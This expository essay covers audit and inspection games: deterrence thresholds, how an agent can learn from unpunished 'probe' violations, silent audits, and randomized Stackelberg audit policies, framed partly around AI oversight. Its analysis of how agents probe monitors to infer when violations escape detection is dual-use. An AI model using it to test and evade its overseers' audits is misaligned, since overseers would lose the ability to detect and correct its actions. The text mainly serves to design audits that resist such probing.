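# Random and changing audits, and what an agent can learn by testing them

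## Audits, probes and the deterrence threshold

An audit is a check on whether someone has kept a rule. Tax offices audit returns, environmental agencies audit emissions reports, arms inspectors visit factories, and AI companies review samples of what their systems do. Checking everything usually costs too much, so auditors have to choose which actions to check and when. Some choose at random, and some also vary how often they check, hoping that anyone who wants to break the rule never learns when it is safe.

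In all these settings, the *overseer* decides which actions to audit. This role is also called the inspector, principal or defender. The *agent* is the person, firm or AI system that might break the rule. The *audit rate* is the probability that the overseer audits a given action. Most of the models assume that an audit of a violation always detects it. Real audits miss some violations, but this is the simplest assumption to start from.

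Suppose a chemical plant files 1,000 emissions reports a year with a regulator whose staff can check 100 of them. The plant's manager could save money by understating some figures but doesn't know how closely the regulator looks. So the manager understates the figures in one minor report and waits to see whether a penalty follows. This is a *probe*, a violation that an agent commits at least partly to learn how likely detection is. If the probe goes unpunished, the manager will be tempted to conclude that understating figures in future reports is less risky.

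Welfare agencies face much the same problem. The US Supplemental Security Income programme pays monthly cash to people who, among other requirements, report less than $2,000 in countable assets. *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents* (Das, Yu and Zhang, 2026) uses this programme as its example. The agency can audit only a fraction of the claims, and applicants take that into account when deciding whether to misreport.

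### Where the models come from

The mathematics began with arms control. In *A Sampling Inspection Problem in Arms Control Agreements*, written for the RAND Corporation, a US research institute, Dresher (1962) asked how an inspector should distribute a fixed number of inspections over a longer series of events. These might be items coming off an assembly line under a treaty that limits military production, or tremors that could be secret explosions under a nuclear test ban. In 1966 Michael Maschler added the case of an inspector who announces a randomised plan and has to follow it. Researchers then applied the models to other fields where inspection is mandatory, as Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir recount in *Inspection Games* (1995). In *Recursive Inspection Games*, von Stengel (2014) lists tax auditing, fare evasion and pollution among the applications.

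Economists took up the subject separately. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), Becker treated offending as an ordinary choice, in which a person commits an offence if its expected utility exceeds what the same time and resources would bring elsewhere. From the 2000s, another family of models, called security games, described a defender who distributes patrols or inspections to deter attackers. Das and colleagues point out that, unlike in auditing, the defender's inspection costs do not grow with the number of attackers.

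### The threshold

In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life*, Becker (1992) traces his interest in crime to a decision about parking. He was driving to Columbia University, late for a student's oral examination, and had to choose between a car park and an illegal spot on the street. He weighed the chance of a ticket and the size of the fine against the price of the car park, parked on the street, and did not get a ticket. As he walked to the examination room, it occurred to him that the city had probably made a similar calculation when it set the fine and the frequency of inspection.

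The agent's side of the calculation depends on only two quantities, its gain g from an undetected violation and its loss L from a detected one. If it keeps the rule, it gains and loses nothing, whether or not it is audited.

| | Overseer audits | Overseer does not audit |
|---|---|---|
| Agent violates | −L | g |
| Agent complies | 0 | 0 |

If the audit rate is q, a single violation is worth (1 − q)g − qL on average. This value is zero when q = g/(g + L) and negative at any higher rate. The fraction g/(g + L) is the *deterrence threshold*, the lowest audit rate at which a single violation has no expected gain.

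Suppose that g = 1 and L = 9, in thousands of dollars. The threshold is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. The plant's manager expects to gain 0.5 from each false report at an audit rate of 5%, to break even at 10%, and to lose 1 at 20%. A regulator that can check 100 reports in 1,000 is exactly at the threshold. At that rate an agent has no reason to prefer false reporting to honest reporting, or the reverse. Modellers usually assume that it complies, since the overseer could make honesty the better choice by auditing slightly more often.

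A bigger penalty lowers the threshold. With L = 99, the regulator would need an audit rate of only 1%, which would cut its audits by nine-tenths. Becker argued that if offenders care only about the average outcome, society does best by pushing the probability of conviction towards zero and raising the punishment to match, because catching people is expensive and imposing a fine costs almost nothing. But he did not think real offenders were like that. In the crime data of the time, the chance of conviction appeared to deter them more than the severity of the sentence did, which in this framework means that they enjoy risk. For such people, g and L have to stand for utilities rather than dollars, and combining rare audits with ruinous fines is a less attractive policy.

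The threshold also applies only to a single violation taken alone, and this limit matters for probes. An agent whose best guess at the audit rate is 12% expects to lose 0.2 on one violation. But if it thinks the true rate might be as low as 2%, at which each violation earns 0.8 on average, it might accept that small expected loss to find out.

### Why a timetable fails

So far the audit rate has been the probability that any given report is audited. Suppose instead that the regulator audits at the 10% threshold rate by checking every tenth report. This deters almost no one, because a manager who has worked out the pattern can file 100 honest reports when checks are due and 900 false ones in between, gaining 900 and losing nothing.

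Switching to another timetable helps only until the manager learns the new one. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, describes this cycle with police and speeding drivers. If the police enforce the limit, drivers slow down. The police can then use their time better elsewhere, so they leave, drivers speed again, and the police return. Whatever definite choices the two sides make, one of them would do better by changing. The game therefore has no Nash equilibrium (a pair of choices from which neither side gains by departing alone) in pure strategies, meaning fixed and predictable ones.

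There is an equilibrium in mixed strategies, in which players choose the probability of each action and let chance pick among them. Tsebelis criticized economists for treating these probabilities as fixed, like the chance of rain, which doesn't depend on whether people go out, even though police respond to speeding. He called this mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaved as though he were alone on the island until he found a footprint.

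### Penalties when the overseer cannot bind itself

The equilibrium odds also depend on the overseer's payoffs. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) gives the simplest version of these. An audit costs the overseer k, and catching a violation brings it a reward r, which is larger than k. If the agent violates with probability x, the overseer gains rx − k on average from an audit, so auditing is worthwhile only when x is at least k/r.

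Suppose an audit costs the regulator 1 and catching a false report is worth 50 to it. It then wants to audit only if at least 2% of reports are false. If it audits 15% of reports, which is above the deterrence threshold, the manager stops cheating. The regulator is then paying for 150 audits a year that catch nothing, so it cuts back. If it cuts to 5%, the manager gains from every false report and falsifies them all. Each audit now nets the regulator 49, so it wants to audit far more. The only equilibrium is an audit rate of exactly 10%, which leaves the manager indifferent, and a violation rate of exactly 2%, which leaves the regulator indifferent.

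Each side's odds therefore depend on the other side's payoffs, so a higher penalty lowers the audit rate and leaves the violation rate unchanged. If a higher penalty raises L from 9 to 19, the threshold drops to 5% and the regulator's audit rate drops with it. The violation rate stays at 2% because k and r have not changed. Tsebelis proved both results for the general two-by-two game and found that paying people more to obey has the same effects. Tsebelis applied this to regulated industries and to hierarchies, where a boss who raises rewards and punishments has less monitoring to do but sees no better conduct. Reducing violations requires changing what the overseer gets from auditing.

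How far to trust this result is disputed. The derivation holds r fixed while L rises. But if a regulator keeps the fines it collects, raising them makes audits more rewarding, so r rises and the violation rate k/r falls. The argument also requires the overseer to notice that conduct has improved and audit less. Tsebelis conceded that violations may drop until the police adjust, and an agency with a fixed yearly inspection quota could take a long time to adjust. As indirect evidence, Tsebelis cited a 1978 review that found no rigorous confirmation that penalties deter crime. This is weak support, because noisy data would lead to the same finding even if penalties did deter crime.

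Tsebelis also argued that players who adapt without calculating end up at the same equilibrium. Ishikawa and Fontanari find instead that when large populations of citizens and inspectors copy whoever is doing better, the rates of crime and inspection circle around the equilibrium without ever reaching it. In small populations, chance eventually makes one side's behaviour uniform. Crime is then more likely to die out if penalties are either high or barely above the gain from crime, and least likely to if they are in between. But because people in this model only imitate, once nobody is breaking the rule, nobody ever tries it again. Crime would not stay at zero if someone occasionally probed, so the finding that high penalties help eliminate crime depends on an assumption that excludes the behaviour of most interest here.

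Rauhut (2009), in *Higher Punishment, Less Control?*, and Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, tested the prediction on people in the laboratory. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the experimental work as showing that inspectors inspect less when punishments are higher, as predicted, but that offenders respond to penalties more than the equilibrium predicts.

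Agarwal and colleagues apply the game to a pair of language models, a solver that writes answers and an auditor that decides whether to send an answer for a fuller check. The paradox still holds in theory. A harsher penalty for the solver lowers the equilibrium audit rate, and the share of good answers depends only on the auditor's rewards. But training changes a model's behaviour gradually and does not generally move the two models towards the equilibrium, so they judge their method mainly by what the trained models do rather than by the formula.

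All of this assumes that the overseer chooses each audit as it goes, without committing to a strategy in advance. Von Stengel shows that an overseer that can commit may use the same audit rate and get full compliance until its inspections run out. Das and colleagues prove that, under such a commitment, a higher penalty can only help the overseer.

### Rule, rate and draw

People who call an audit policy unpredictable may mean that its rule, its rate or its draw is unpredictable. The *rule* is the procedure the overseer uses to choose what to audit, such as "roll a ten-sided die for each report", "every tenth report", or "one report in ten in strict years and one in fifty in lax years". The *rate* is the probability, under that rule, that a particular report is audited. The *draw* is the actual selection, such as report 417 being audited and report 418 not.

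Von Stengel, following Maschler, pictures the inspector with a roulette wheel. The inspector can publish the odds and let the inspected party verify them. The wheel spins as the inspected party makes its choice, so knowing the odds doesn't reveal where the ball will land. Only the draw has to stay secret. If it leaks, the deterrence threshold stops mattering, because the inspected party falsifies the reports that nobody will read.

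An agent may also know some of these things but not others. A manager who knows that the regulator rolls a fair ten-sided die for each report knows the rule and the rate, but not the draw. A manager who knows that some years are strict and others lax, but not which kind this year is, knows the rule but not the rate. A manager who has read in an annual report that the regulator checks 10% of filings knows the average rate, but may not know whether the regulator picks filings at random or on a schedule.

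Even a fully published rule can make one audit depend on another. In Dresher's game, the inspected party can count the inspector's visits. Suppose the regulator can audit only one of two reports, with g = 1 and L = 9 as before, and the manager can see whether the audit has been used. By von Stengel's formulas, the regulator should audit the first report with probability 1/11 and, if it does not, audit the second for certain. A manager who falsifies the first report and is not audited therefore knows that the second will be. In the example of strict and lax years, escaping an audit would instead suggest that the next one was slightly less likely. When can an agent learn something about the next audit from an unpunished probe?

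## What one unpunished probe reveals

An agent can learn from an unpunished probe if it did not already know the audit rate, or if the overseer's audits depend on one another. For the plant's manager, with the same gain of 1 and loss of 9 (in thousands of dollars), the next false report is worth 1 − 10q if the manager estimates the audit rate at q. The regulator can audit one report in ten on average in several ways, and what the manager should conclude from one unpunished false report depends on which the regulator uses.

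The manager can work this out with Bayes' rule, a formula for revising beliefs from evidence. The manager lists the possible audit rates and gives each a probability. After the probe, the manager multiplies each probability by the chance of escaping at that rate, then rescales the results to add up to one. Low rates become more probable because escapes are more common under them. The new estimate is the average of the possible rates, weighted by their revised probabilities.

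### Four ways to audit one report in ten

In the simplest design, the regulator announces an audit rate of 10% and rolls a fair ten-sided die for every report. The manager has only one possible rate to consider, so the estimate stays at 10% after one escape, fifty escapes, or an audit. Kasper and Rablen (2023) make the same point about the standard laboratory tax game in *Tax compliance after an audit*. Participants in that game already know the fixed audit probability, so they learn nothing about it from being audited.

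A regulator might instead choose a fixed audit rate and never disclose it. Suppose the manager's beliefs about the rate follow a beta distribution, a standard family of curves for describing uncertainty about a probability. The manager starts with Beta(1, 9), roughly the belief of someone who has seen one audit and nine escapes, and estimates the rate at its mean, which is 1/(1 + 9), or 10%. Each further audit adds one to the first number, and each escape adds one to the second. After n unpunished probes the estimate is therefore 1/(10 + n), which is 9.1% after one and 5% after ten. If the regulator had caught the first probe, the estimate would have risen to 2/11, or 18%.

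Suppose the regulator instead varies the rate in secret, auditing half of all reports in strict months and none in lax months. One month in five is strict, so the average is still 10%. If the manager files one false report in each of 100 months, about 20 of them fall in strict months, and the regulator catches about 10 of those. The other 90 go unpunished, and only 10 of those 90 were filed in strict months. One unpunished false report therefore lowers the probability that the current month is strict from 1/5 to 1/9, and the estimated audit rate for that month from 10% to 5.6%.

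How much this helps the manager later depends on how long each regime lasts. Suppose that each month the regulator keeps the current regime with probability λ, and otherwise chooses afresh with a one-in-five chance of a strict month. The estimate for k months after the unpunished probe is then 0.10 − 0.044·λ^k, where 0.044 is the fall in the estimate for the month of the probe. That fall shrinks by a factor of λ each month. At λ = 0.9, strict spells last about a year on average and lax ones about four years, and the estimate for the next month is 6%. At λ = 0.5 it is 7.8%. If the regulator chooses afresh every month, λ is 0 and the estimate for the next month is 10% again.

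A regulator with a fixed budget may prefer a quota, such as one audit in each batch of ten reports, at a position it picks at random. If it skips the first report, the audit must fall on one of the other nine, so the chance of an audit on the second report rises to 1/9. The chance keeps rising with each skipped report, until the tenth is certain to be audited if the first nine were not. But once the manager sees the audit happen, they know that no later report in the batch will be audited. A manager who files honestly until then and falsifies every later report gets an average of 4.5 false reports per batch past the regulator at no risk.

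The table compares the designs. The estimate is 10% in every row before the first probe, and the manager makes one probe per period.

| Design | Estimate after one unpunished probe | Value of the next false report | Estimate after ten unpunished probes in a row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known 10% rate, independent draws | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Fixed secret rate, Beta(1, 9) beliefs | 9.1% | 0.09 | 5% |
| Hidden regimes, λ = 0.9 | 6% | 0.40 | 1.9% |
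| Hidden regimes, λ = 0.5 | 7.8% | 0.22 | 6.8% |
| Hidden regimes, λ = 0 | 10% | 0 | 10% |
| Quota of one audit in ten | 11.1% | −0.11 | Cannot happen |

An escape moves the estimate much further under the slow hidden regimes than under the fixed secret rate because the agent's beliefs about the rate are more spread out. *The Role of Experience in Deterring Crime* (Miceli, Segerson and Earnhart, 2022) shows that an escape lowers the estimate by σ²/(1 − m), where m is the mean of those beliefs and σ² is their variance (a measure of how spread out they are). The paper applies this formula to beta distributions, but it follows from Bayes' rule for any distribution. Beta(1, 9) has a variance of 0.008, so an escape lowers the estimate by 0.9 percentage points. Beliefs split between 0 and 50% have a variance of 0.04, so an escape lowers it by 4.4 points. A regulator that swings between extremes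 to keep the manager guessing therefore makes each escape much more informative.

Slow change also keeps probes informative for longer. Under a fixed rate, the variance shrinks as the agent gathers evidence. Miceli and colleagues point out that it approaches zero, so experience eventually stops mattering. With hidden regimes, the agent always has something new to learn. If a manager escapes ten times at λ = 0.9 and then stops probing, the estimate drifts back from 1.9% to above 9% over two years, and a new probe is then almost as informative as the first. So a rate can change constantly and still be fairly predictable from one month to the next.

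### Why a secret rate can invite probing

On average, probing leaves the agent's estimate of its chance of being caught unchanged, because the small drops from common escapes exactly offset the large rises from rare detections. The agent still benefits because it can act on what it learns, carrying on after an escape and stopping after a detection.

Suppose the manager has two reports to file. The regulator has secretly fixed its audit rate at either 0 or 20%, with equal odds. If the regulator catches a false report, the manager loses 9 and the game ends.

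The average audit rate is 10%, so the first false report has an expected value of $0. But the manager has a 90% chance of escaping, and an escape lowers the probability of the 20% rate from 1/2 to 4/9. That lowers the estimated audit rate to 8.9%, so a second false report is worth about $111. A manager who falsifies the first report, and then the second if nothing happens, therefore has a 90% chance of reaching that $111 opportunity and can expect to make $100, even though the average audit rate is exactly at the deterrence threshold.

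To deter this plan, the regulator has to audit more. If it keeps the equal odds and the lax rate of 0, it must raise the strict rate from 20% to about 21.2%, which makes the average about 10.6%. The first false report then loses about 0.06 on average, which cancels the value of being able to continue. The result would be the same if detection didn't end the game, because a manager who stayed in post after being caught would know that the strict rate applied and would file honestly.

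The extra 0.6 points grows with the number of reports. With ten reports and rates of 0 or 20%, falsifying until caught is worth about 2.8. Raising the strict rate may not be enough to make probing unprofitable. Suppose the possible rates are 0 and 100%, so that the average is 50%, five times the threshold. A manager who falsifies until caught has an even chance of losing 9 on the first report and an even chance of gaining 10 over all ten. The average profit is 0.5, so the manager should still probe.

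Redrawing the rate before each report removes the premium. The manager may still escape on the first report, but the rate for the second is drawn anew and averages 10%, so neither report is worth anything. If the rate changes only sometimes between reports, the premium in the two-report example is 0.1λ.

Snow and Warren (2007), in *Audit Uncertainty, Bayesian Updating, and Tax Evasion*, reach a similar conclusion about taxpayers who revise their estimate of the audit probability after each year's experience. For a variety of attitudes to risk, this updating increases both present and expected future evasion and reduces what the government collects, including fines. They conclude that the US Internal Revenue Service may gain little from keeping its audit probabilities secret.

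### Probing as experimentation

The manager's problem is a kind that economists and statisticians call a two-armed bandit, after a slot machine with two levers, or arms. The safe arm has a known payoff and the risky arm an unknown one. Pulling the risky arm brings a payoff and information about future pulls. That information has an *option value*, because the player can change course after seeing the result. In the two-report example the option value is 0.1.

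*A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing* (Rothschild, 1974) applies the idea to a firm that does not know the demand for its product and can learn about it by trying different prices. *Strategic Experimentation with Exponential Bandits* (Keller, Rady and Cripps, 2004) studies a continuous-time version of Rothschild's model. The risky arm either pays out at random moments or never pays, and the player grows more pessimistic the longer they try it without a payout. The player still keeps trying the risky arm for some time after it has become the worse bet in the short run, because a single payout would show that the arm is good.

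Violations work the other way round, because the most informative event is a bad one. *Breakdowns* (Keller and Rady, 2015) analyses this case, using the example of an aircraft manufacturer that tries a new type of battery without knowing how often it will fail. The manufacturer becomes more pessimistic after each failure and more optimistic the longer it goes without one.

Their formula for a single player shows how much the option value matters over a long horizon. Suppose that violating saves the manager 1 a month and that each detection costs 10, made up of the lost gain and a further loss of 9. The regulator detects violations at a rate of either 0 or 0.2 a month. A manager who cares only about the present would violate if the probability of the strict rate was below 50%, an average rate of 0.1 a month. A manager who discounts the future at 10% a month would violate at any probability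 below 75%, an average of 0.15. The more patient the manager, the closer this limit gets to 100%. Once such a manager starts violating, only a detection will stop the violations, because each month without one makes violating look safer.

An optimal experimenter can also give up too soon. Keller and colleagues note that in Rothschild's model, players sometimes switch to the safe arm for good even though the risky one is better. Likewise, if a lax regulator happens to catch a manager early, the manager may never try again.

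Agents can also learn from one another. Keller and Rady find that players who can see each other's results are willing to experiment at more pessimistic beliefs than a lone player would be. With the same numbers, two managers who shared everything they learned and acted in their common interest would begin violating even if the probability of the strict rate were as high as 83%.

Sah's *Social Osmosis and Patterns of Crime* (1991) brought this kind of learning into the economics of crime. Earlier models in Becker's tradition usually treated the perceived chance of punishment as given and the same for everyone. In Sah's model, people estimate it from what has happened to them and their acquaintances, which helps explain why some groups commit more crime than others in similar circumstances.

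Criminologists call the fall in perceived risk after an unpunished offence the experiential effect. *Perceived Risk and Social Control* raises it as a problem for surveys that find more offending among people who think punishment unlikely. Respondents may have offended up to a year before researchers asked them about risk, so the offending could have caused the low estimates rather than the other way round. Offenders may also learn the size of the penalty by offending, which Ben-Shahar (1997) considers in *Playing without a rulebook*.

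Unlike in Rothschild's problem, the other side may respond to the experiment. *Price Experimentation with Strategic Buyers* considers a buyer who may reject a price to influence the next one. The seller then often does best to post prices from which it learns nothing useful. An overseer also has some control over what an agent can learn from a probe.

### Silent audits and delayed sanctions

If the regulator tells plants about every audit, the manager has no need to probe, because honest reports are as good as false ones for learning how often audits happen and carry no risk. In the design with strict and lax months, a single audit of an honest report shows that the month is strict.

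Under *silent audits*, an agent hears of an audit only if it leads to a sanction. The manager therefore learns nothing about the audit rate from reporting honestly, and has to break the rules to find out. Silence also stops the manager from exploiting a quota by waiting for the audit and then falsifying the rest of the batch. The exception is when the regulator has already caught a false report, because the sanction reveals that it has used up its audit.

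An escape is also weaker evidence if audits miss some violations. *Audit Silence and the Capacity Trap* (2025) distinguishes between no audit, an audit that finds nothing and an audit that detects a violation. In its model, a firm does not know how much capacity the inspector has, and it could learn nothing about capacity from the absence of an audit if all types of inspector audited at the same fixed rate. An audit that finds nothing does not prove that the firm complied, and it can even raise the risk of detection that an undetected violator expects. Suppose the manager starts with Beta(1, 9) beliefs about the audit rate and files a false report, which the regulator audits without finding the violation. The manager's estimate of the audit rate rises from 10% to 18%. If audits catch half of all violations, the estimated risk of detection on the next false report rises from 5% to 9%.

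Often the manager cannot see whether an audit took place and knows only that no sanction has arrived. Let s be the probability that an audited violation would have led to a visible sanction by now. By Bayes' rule, the manager's estimate of the audit rate falls by sσ²/(1 − sm), which is the formula of Miceli and colleagues when s = 1 and zero when s = 0. In a month that may be strict or lax, the estimate falls by 2.1 points if s = 1/2, compared with 4.4 if s = 1.

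The formula also covers an agent that watches someone else without knowing whether that person broke the rule, with s as the probability that they did. Suppose a second manager, who also has Beta(1, 9) beliefs, thinks there is an even chance that the first plant falsified its report. If no penalty follows, the second manager's estimate falls only to 9.6%, compared with 9.1% if the manager knew the report was false. For this reason, Miceli and colleagues suggest that authorities may do better to publicise punishments and keep quiet about unpunished violations.

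Delayed sanctions make s small at first. If penalties take at least a year to arrive, a manager learns nothing from a month without one, and by the time the absence of a penalty is informative, the regime may have changed. With λ = 0.9 and immediate sanctions, an escape lowers the manager's estimate for the next month to 6%. With a 12-month delay, the manager can't be sure of the escape until the delay has passed, and the estimate for that month falls only to 8.7%. In the two-report example, withholding the result of the first audit until the manager has filed both reports removes the premium.

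This last result assumes that every detected violation carries its own penalty. If the regulator's harshest penalty is to have the manager dismissed, which it can do only once, then delay weakens the deterrent against a second violation, because the manager may already be facing dismissal for the first. An overseer that waits also fails to stop harmful violations when it could. Delay therefore makes most sense where single violations do little damage and penalties add up.

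### Publish the rate or redraw it

An overseer can make an unpunished probe useless as evidence about future audits in two ways. It can publish a steady audit rate but keep secret which actions will be audited, or it can keep the rate secret and redraw it so often that whatever the agent learns is out of date by the time it next acts.

How often the regulator must redraw its audit rate depends on how quickly the agent can act on the result of a probe. Suppose the regulator redraws the rate every month but issues penalties within a day. A manager who files 80 reports a month can then use the first few as probes for the others, because the rate stays fixed until the next month. To prevent this, the regulator would have to redraw for every report, or at least before the result of the first one reaches the manager. Long police crackdowns instead keep the rate steady long enough for people to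 learn from a probe and act on the result.

*Non-Stationary Bandit Learning via Predictive Sampling* (Liu, Kuang and Van Roy, 2022) calls the underlying property information durability, meaning how much an observation made now still bears on later rewards. In the paper's example, a player repeatedly chooses between two coins and wins a dollar for heads. The first coin lands heads 99% of the time. The second always lands heads or always lands tails, with equal odds, but at every step there is a 99% chance that it is replaced by another coin drawn the same way. One toss shows which kind the second coin is, but that coin will almost certainly have been replaced by the next toss, so the best strategy is always to choose the first.

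Frequent redrawing removes the reason to probe, but an agent with a poor exploration rule may keep probing anyway. Thompson sampling, a widely used learning algorithm, draws a plausible guess about each option and picks whichever looks best. In the coin game it tosses the second coin almost half the time and earns at most 75 cents a turn, when it could have earned 99.

Redrawing the audit rate for every report leaves a rational agent with the same 10% estimate as a published rate would. One argument for keeping the rate secret anyway is that people dislike not knowing the odds. Snow and Warren (2005), in *Ambiguity about Audit Probability, Tax Compliance, and Taxpayer Welfare*, show that more uncertainty about the audit probability increases compliance among taxpayers who are averse to that uncertainty and reduces it among those who like it. Experiments have found both kinds of people, and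 a tax authority cannot tell them apart, so Snow and Warren doubt that the policy works. The case for secrecy therefore depends on how taxpayers feel about uncertainty, whereas even an agent that cares only about its average return has an incentive to probe a fixed secret rate.

An overseer might also keep the rate secret and choose when to reveal it. *Bayesian Dissuasion with Bandit Exploration* (2024) models a sender that knows the true risk and can inform an agent who is learning about it by experiment. The paper applies this to warnings from a tax administration. The administration may be able to time a warning based on a taxpayer's past behaviour if it can observe that behaviour, but it has to rely on past convictions if it can establish violations only through full inspections. If it chose whom to warn by analysing tax data, a taxpayer who gets a letter also learns something about its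 ability to spot violations.

Both ways of making probes worthless require the agent to know the rule. Suppose the regulator rolls its ten-sided die for every report but tells no one, and the manager starts with Beta(1, 9) beliefs about a fixed rate. The manager has a 35% chance of escaping ten times in a row, and would then estimate the rate at 5% and expect to gain $500 from the next false report. The true expected gain is still zero, but the manager will go on falsifying reports. To prevent this, the regulator has to publish its rule, and the manager has to believe the regulator will follow it.

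## Committing to a random audit policy

An overseer that publishes its audit rates and then has to keep to them is the leader in a *Stackelberg game*. The economist Heinrich von Stackelberg described the idea in the 1930s using two competing firms, where one gains by committing to a level of output before its rival chooses. In a *Stackelberg security game*, the leader is a defender who has too few guards or inspectors for all the targets and commits to a probability of covering each one. The attacker sees these probabilities, but not which targets the defender has randomly chosen to cover, and attacks the target with the highest expected payoff.

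Los Angeles International Airport, the US Coast Guard and the Federal Air Marshals Service have all used these games to schedule patrols. Kim, Choo and colleagues (2026), in *Incentive-Aware AI Safety via Strategic Resource Allocation*, put the savings to the US government at more than $100 million. In an audit, the targets are the actions the agent might falsify, and the coverage probabilities are the audit rates.

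### Dividing the audits between two targets

Suppose the plant files one routine report and one major report each week, and the manager can falsify at most one of them. In thousands of dollars, a false routine report gains 1, a false major report gains 3, and detection costs 9 in either case. The deterrence thresholds are therefore 10% and 25%. To deter both kinds, the regulator would need an average of 0.35 audits a week, but its budget covers only 0.3. Its best policy against the manager is to split the audits so that the manager's more profitable option is worth as little as possible.

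| Split of the 0.3 audits | Routine rate | Major rate | Value of a false routine report | Value of a false major report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | 15% | 15% | −0.50 | 1.20 |
| Everything on major reports | 0% | 30% | 1.00 | −0.60 |
| In proportion to the thresholds | 8.6% | 21.4% | 0.14 | 0.43 |
| Equal payoffs | 7.3% | 22.7% | 0.27 | 0.27 |

The audit rates should make both kinds of false report worth the same amount, m, to the manager. *The Power of Initial Investigation in Audit Games* (Liu and Shen, 2026) gives the formula for each rate as (gain − m)/(gain + loss), which here means (1 − m)/10 and (3 − m)/12. The two rates add up to 0.3 when m is about 0.27. Any other split of that 0.3 makes one kind of false report worth more than 0.27, and the manager will choose that kind.

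That would be enough if the game were *zero-sum*, meaning that the regulator loses whatever the manager gains, but the harm from a false report rarely equals what the manager saves. Suppose an undetected false report causes 2 units of damage if it is routine and 10 if it is major, and detection prevents the damage. The regulator then also cares which kind the manager chooses.

In 2006 Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm showed how to solve such games with one linear program per target. (A linear program finds the highest or lowest value of a linear function under linear constraints.) Each program finds the best rates for the defender among those that fit the budget and make that target the attacker's best choice. The defender then uses the best of these solutions.

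In the example, both programs give audit rates of 7.3% for routine reports and 22.7% for major ones. At these rates, the manager is indifferent between falsifying the routine report and falsifying the major one, but the regulator's expected loss is about 1.9 a week in the first case and 7.7 in the second. The standard solution assumes that an indifferent manager chooses the violation that is less harmful to the regulator. The regulator can make the manager prefer that violation by auditing 7.2% of routine reports and 22.8% of major ones, since a false routine report is then worth 0.28 to the manager and a false major report 0.26.

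### What the manager gains from testing a published policy

The manager learns nothing by testing a committed random audit policy if the draws are independent, as with the ten-sided die. After an escape, the next false routine report is still worth 0.28, so the manager keeps falsifying. Commitment doesn't remove this profit, which exists only because the regulator's budget is 0.05 audits a week short of deterring both kinds of false report.

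Commitment also helps the regulator by changing which reports the manager falsifies. If the two sides chose at the same moment, the manager could not falsify only routine reports, because the regulator would then shift its audits to them. The equilibrium audit rates would still be 7.3% and 22.7%, but the manager would falsify the major report one week in six. The regulator's average loss would rise from about 1.9 to 2.8.

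The audit rates are the same with and without commitment because of a more general property of security games. In 2011 Dmytro Korzhyk and colleagues proved that in a large class of these games, every optimal policy for a defender who commits is also an equilibrium policy for one who doesn't. The main condition is that a defender who can cover a group of targets can also cover any subset of them. When this holds, a defender can use the same rates without knowing whether the attacker has studied the policy.

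Korzhyk and co-authors also found that these properties often fail when an attacker can attack several targets at once, as is normal in auditing. If the manager can falsify both reports every week, the equal-payoff rates leave both violations profitable, and the regulator loses 9.6 a week. The regulator would do better to deter one kind completely by auditing 25% of major reports and 5% of routine ones, which cuts the loss to 1.9.

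### When the agent has to infer the policy

Few agents ever see an audit policy, so they have to infer it from the audits they observe. An, Kempe and colleagues (2012), in *Security Games with Limited Surveillance*, modelled an attacker who starts with beliefs about the defender's policy and updates them after each observation. They point out that most earlier work had assumed attackers could learn the exact policy. Their methods compute a defender's best response to an attacker who makes a given number of observations, and the defender has to know that number. A 2013 follow-up added a penalty for each observation and let the attacker decide whether to make another.

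In *Lazy Defenders Are Almost Optimal Against Diligent Attackers*, Blum, Haghtalab and Procaccia (2014) asked whether defenders need to account for an attacker's limited observations. Their lazy defender plans as if the attacker knew the policy exactly. The real attacker has seen only k past draws and takes the observed frequencies to be the true probabilities. In a zero-sum game, the lazy defender's policy guarantees a minimum payoff whatever the attacker does, so the attacker's ignorance can't hurt the defender, who can only miss a chance to exploit the attacker's mistakes.

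They proved that the missed gain is at most of the order of √(ln(mdk)/k), where payoffs range from −1 to 1, m is the number of inspectors, d is the number of targets each can cover at once, and k is the number of observations the attacker makes. If the attacker never overestimates how exposed a target is by more than ε, the defender can gain at most 2ε from the errors, and large errors become rare as observations accumulate. The bound doesn't depend on the total number of targets, because the attacker sees at most mdk targets covered in k observations and considers only the most valuable of the rest.

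The strength of this guarantee depends on k. With one inspector who covers one target at a time, the constants in the proof limit the missed gain to at most 0.45 after 100 observations and 0.06 after 10,000. The first limit guarantees little, since it is nearly a quarter of the payoff scale, but the actual missed gain may be smaller. In the example that Blum and colleagues use to show that the limit can't fall much faster, the missed gain after 100 observations is at least about 0.016.

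The lazy policy can miss much more if each draw covers many targets and the attacker has seen few draws. Suppose the defender can cover 10 of 100 targets, and 20 of the 100 are slightly more tempting than the others. A lazy defender covers every target about 10% of the time. In a construction based on theirs, the defender rotates at random among six patterns, each covering half of the 20 tempting targets. Any three patterns leave at least one of the 20 uncovered. An attacker who has seen three draws finds a tempting target that was never covered, attacks it, and meets an inspector half the time. This works only against a naive attacker, because one who understood that three observations prove little would be harder to catch.

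The result does not hold outside zero-sum games. Blum and colleagues construct a game in which the lazy defender falls short by almost half a point even when k is large. The plant example shows how this can happen. Suppose the manager watches 100 weeks of audits at 7.2% and 22.8% and treats the observed frequencies as the true rates. Sampling error hides the small difference between the two payoffs, so the manager is about as likely to falsify the major report as the routine one. The regulator's average loss rises from 1.9 to about 4.8. If it audits 3% of routine reports and 27% of major ones instead, the manager chooses the routine report about 95% of the time and the loss falls to about 2.2. A regulator whose agents have to estimate its rates should therefore leave a margin between the agents' payoffs.

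These models also make learning easier than it often is in auditing, because their attackers can watch patrols without risk. Under silent audits, the manager can gather observations only by filing false reports. If the regulator could audit 30% of major reports, the manager would lose an average of 0.6 per probe, or 60 over 100 probes, which is 20 times the gain from one undetected false report.

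### When one audit gives away another

A policy can leak information even when its audit rates are known exactly, because the draws for different targets may be linked. For example, an air marshal who flies out on one plane has to fly back on another, and an inspector who spends the morning at one plant can only reach certain others in the afternoon.

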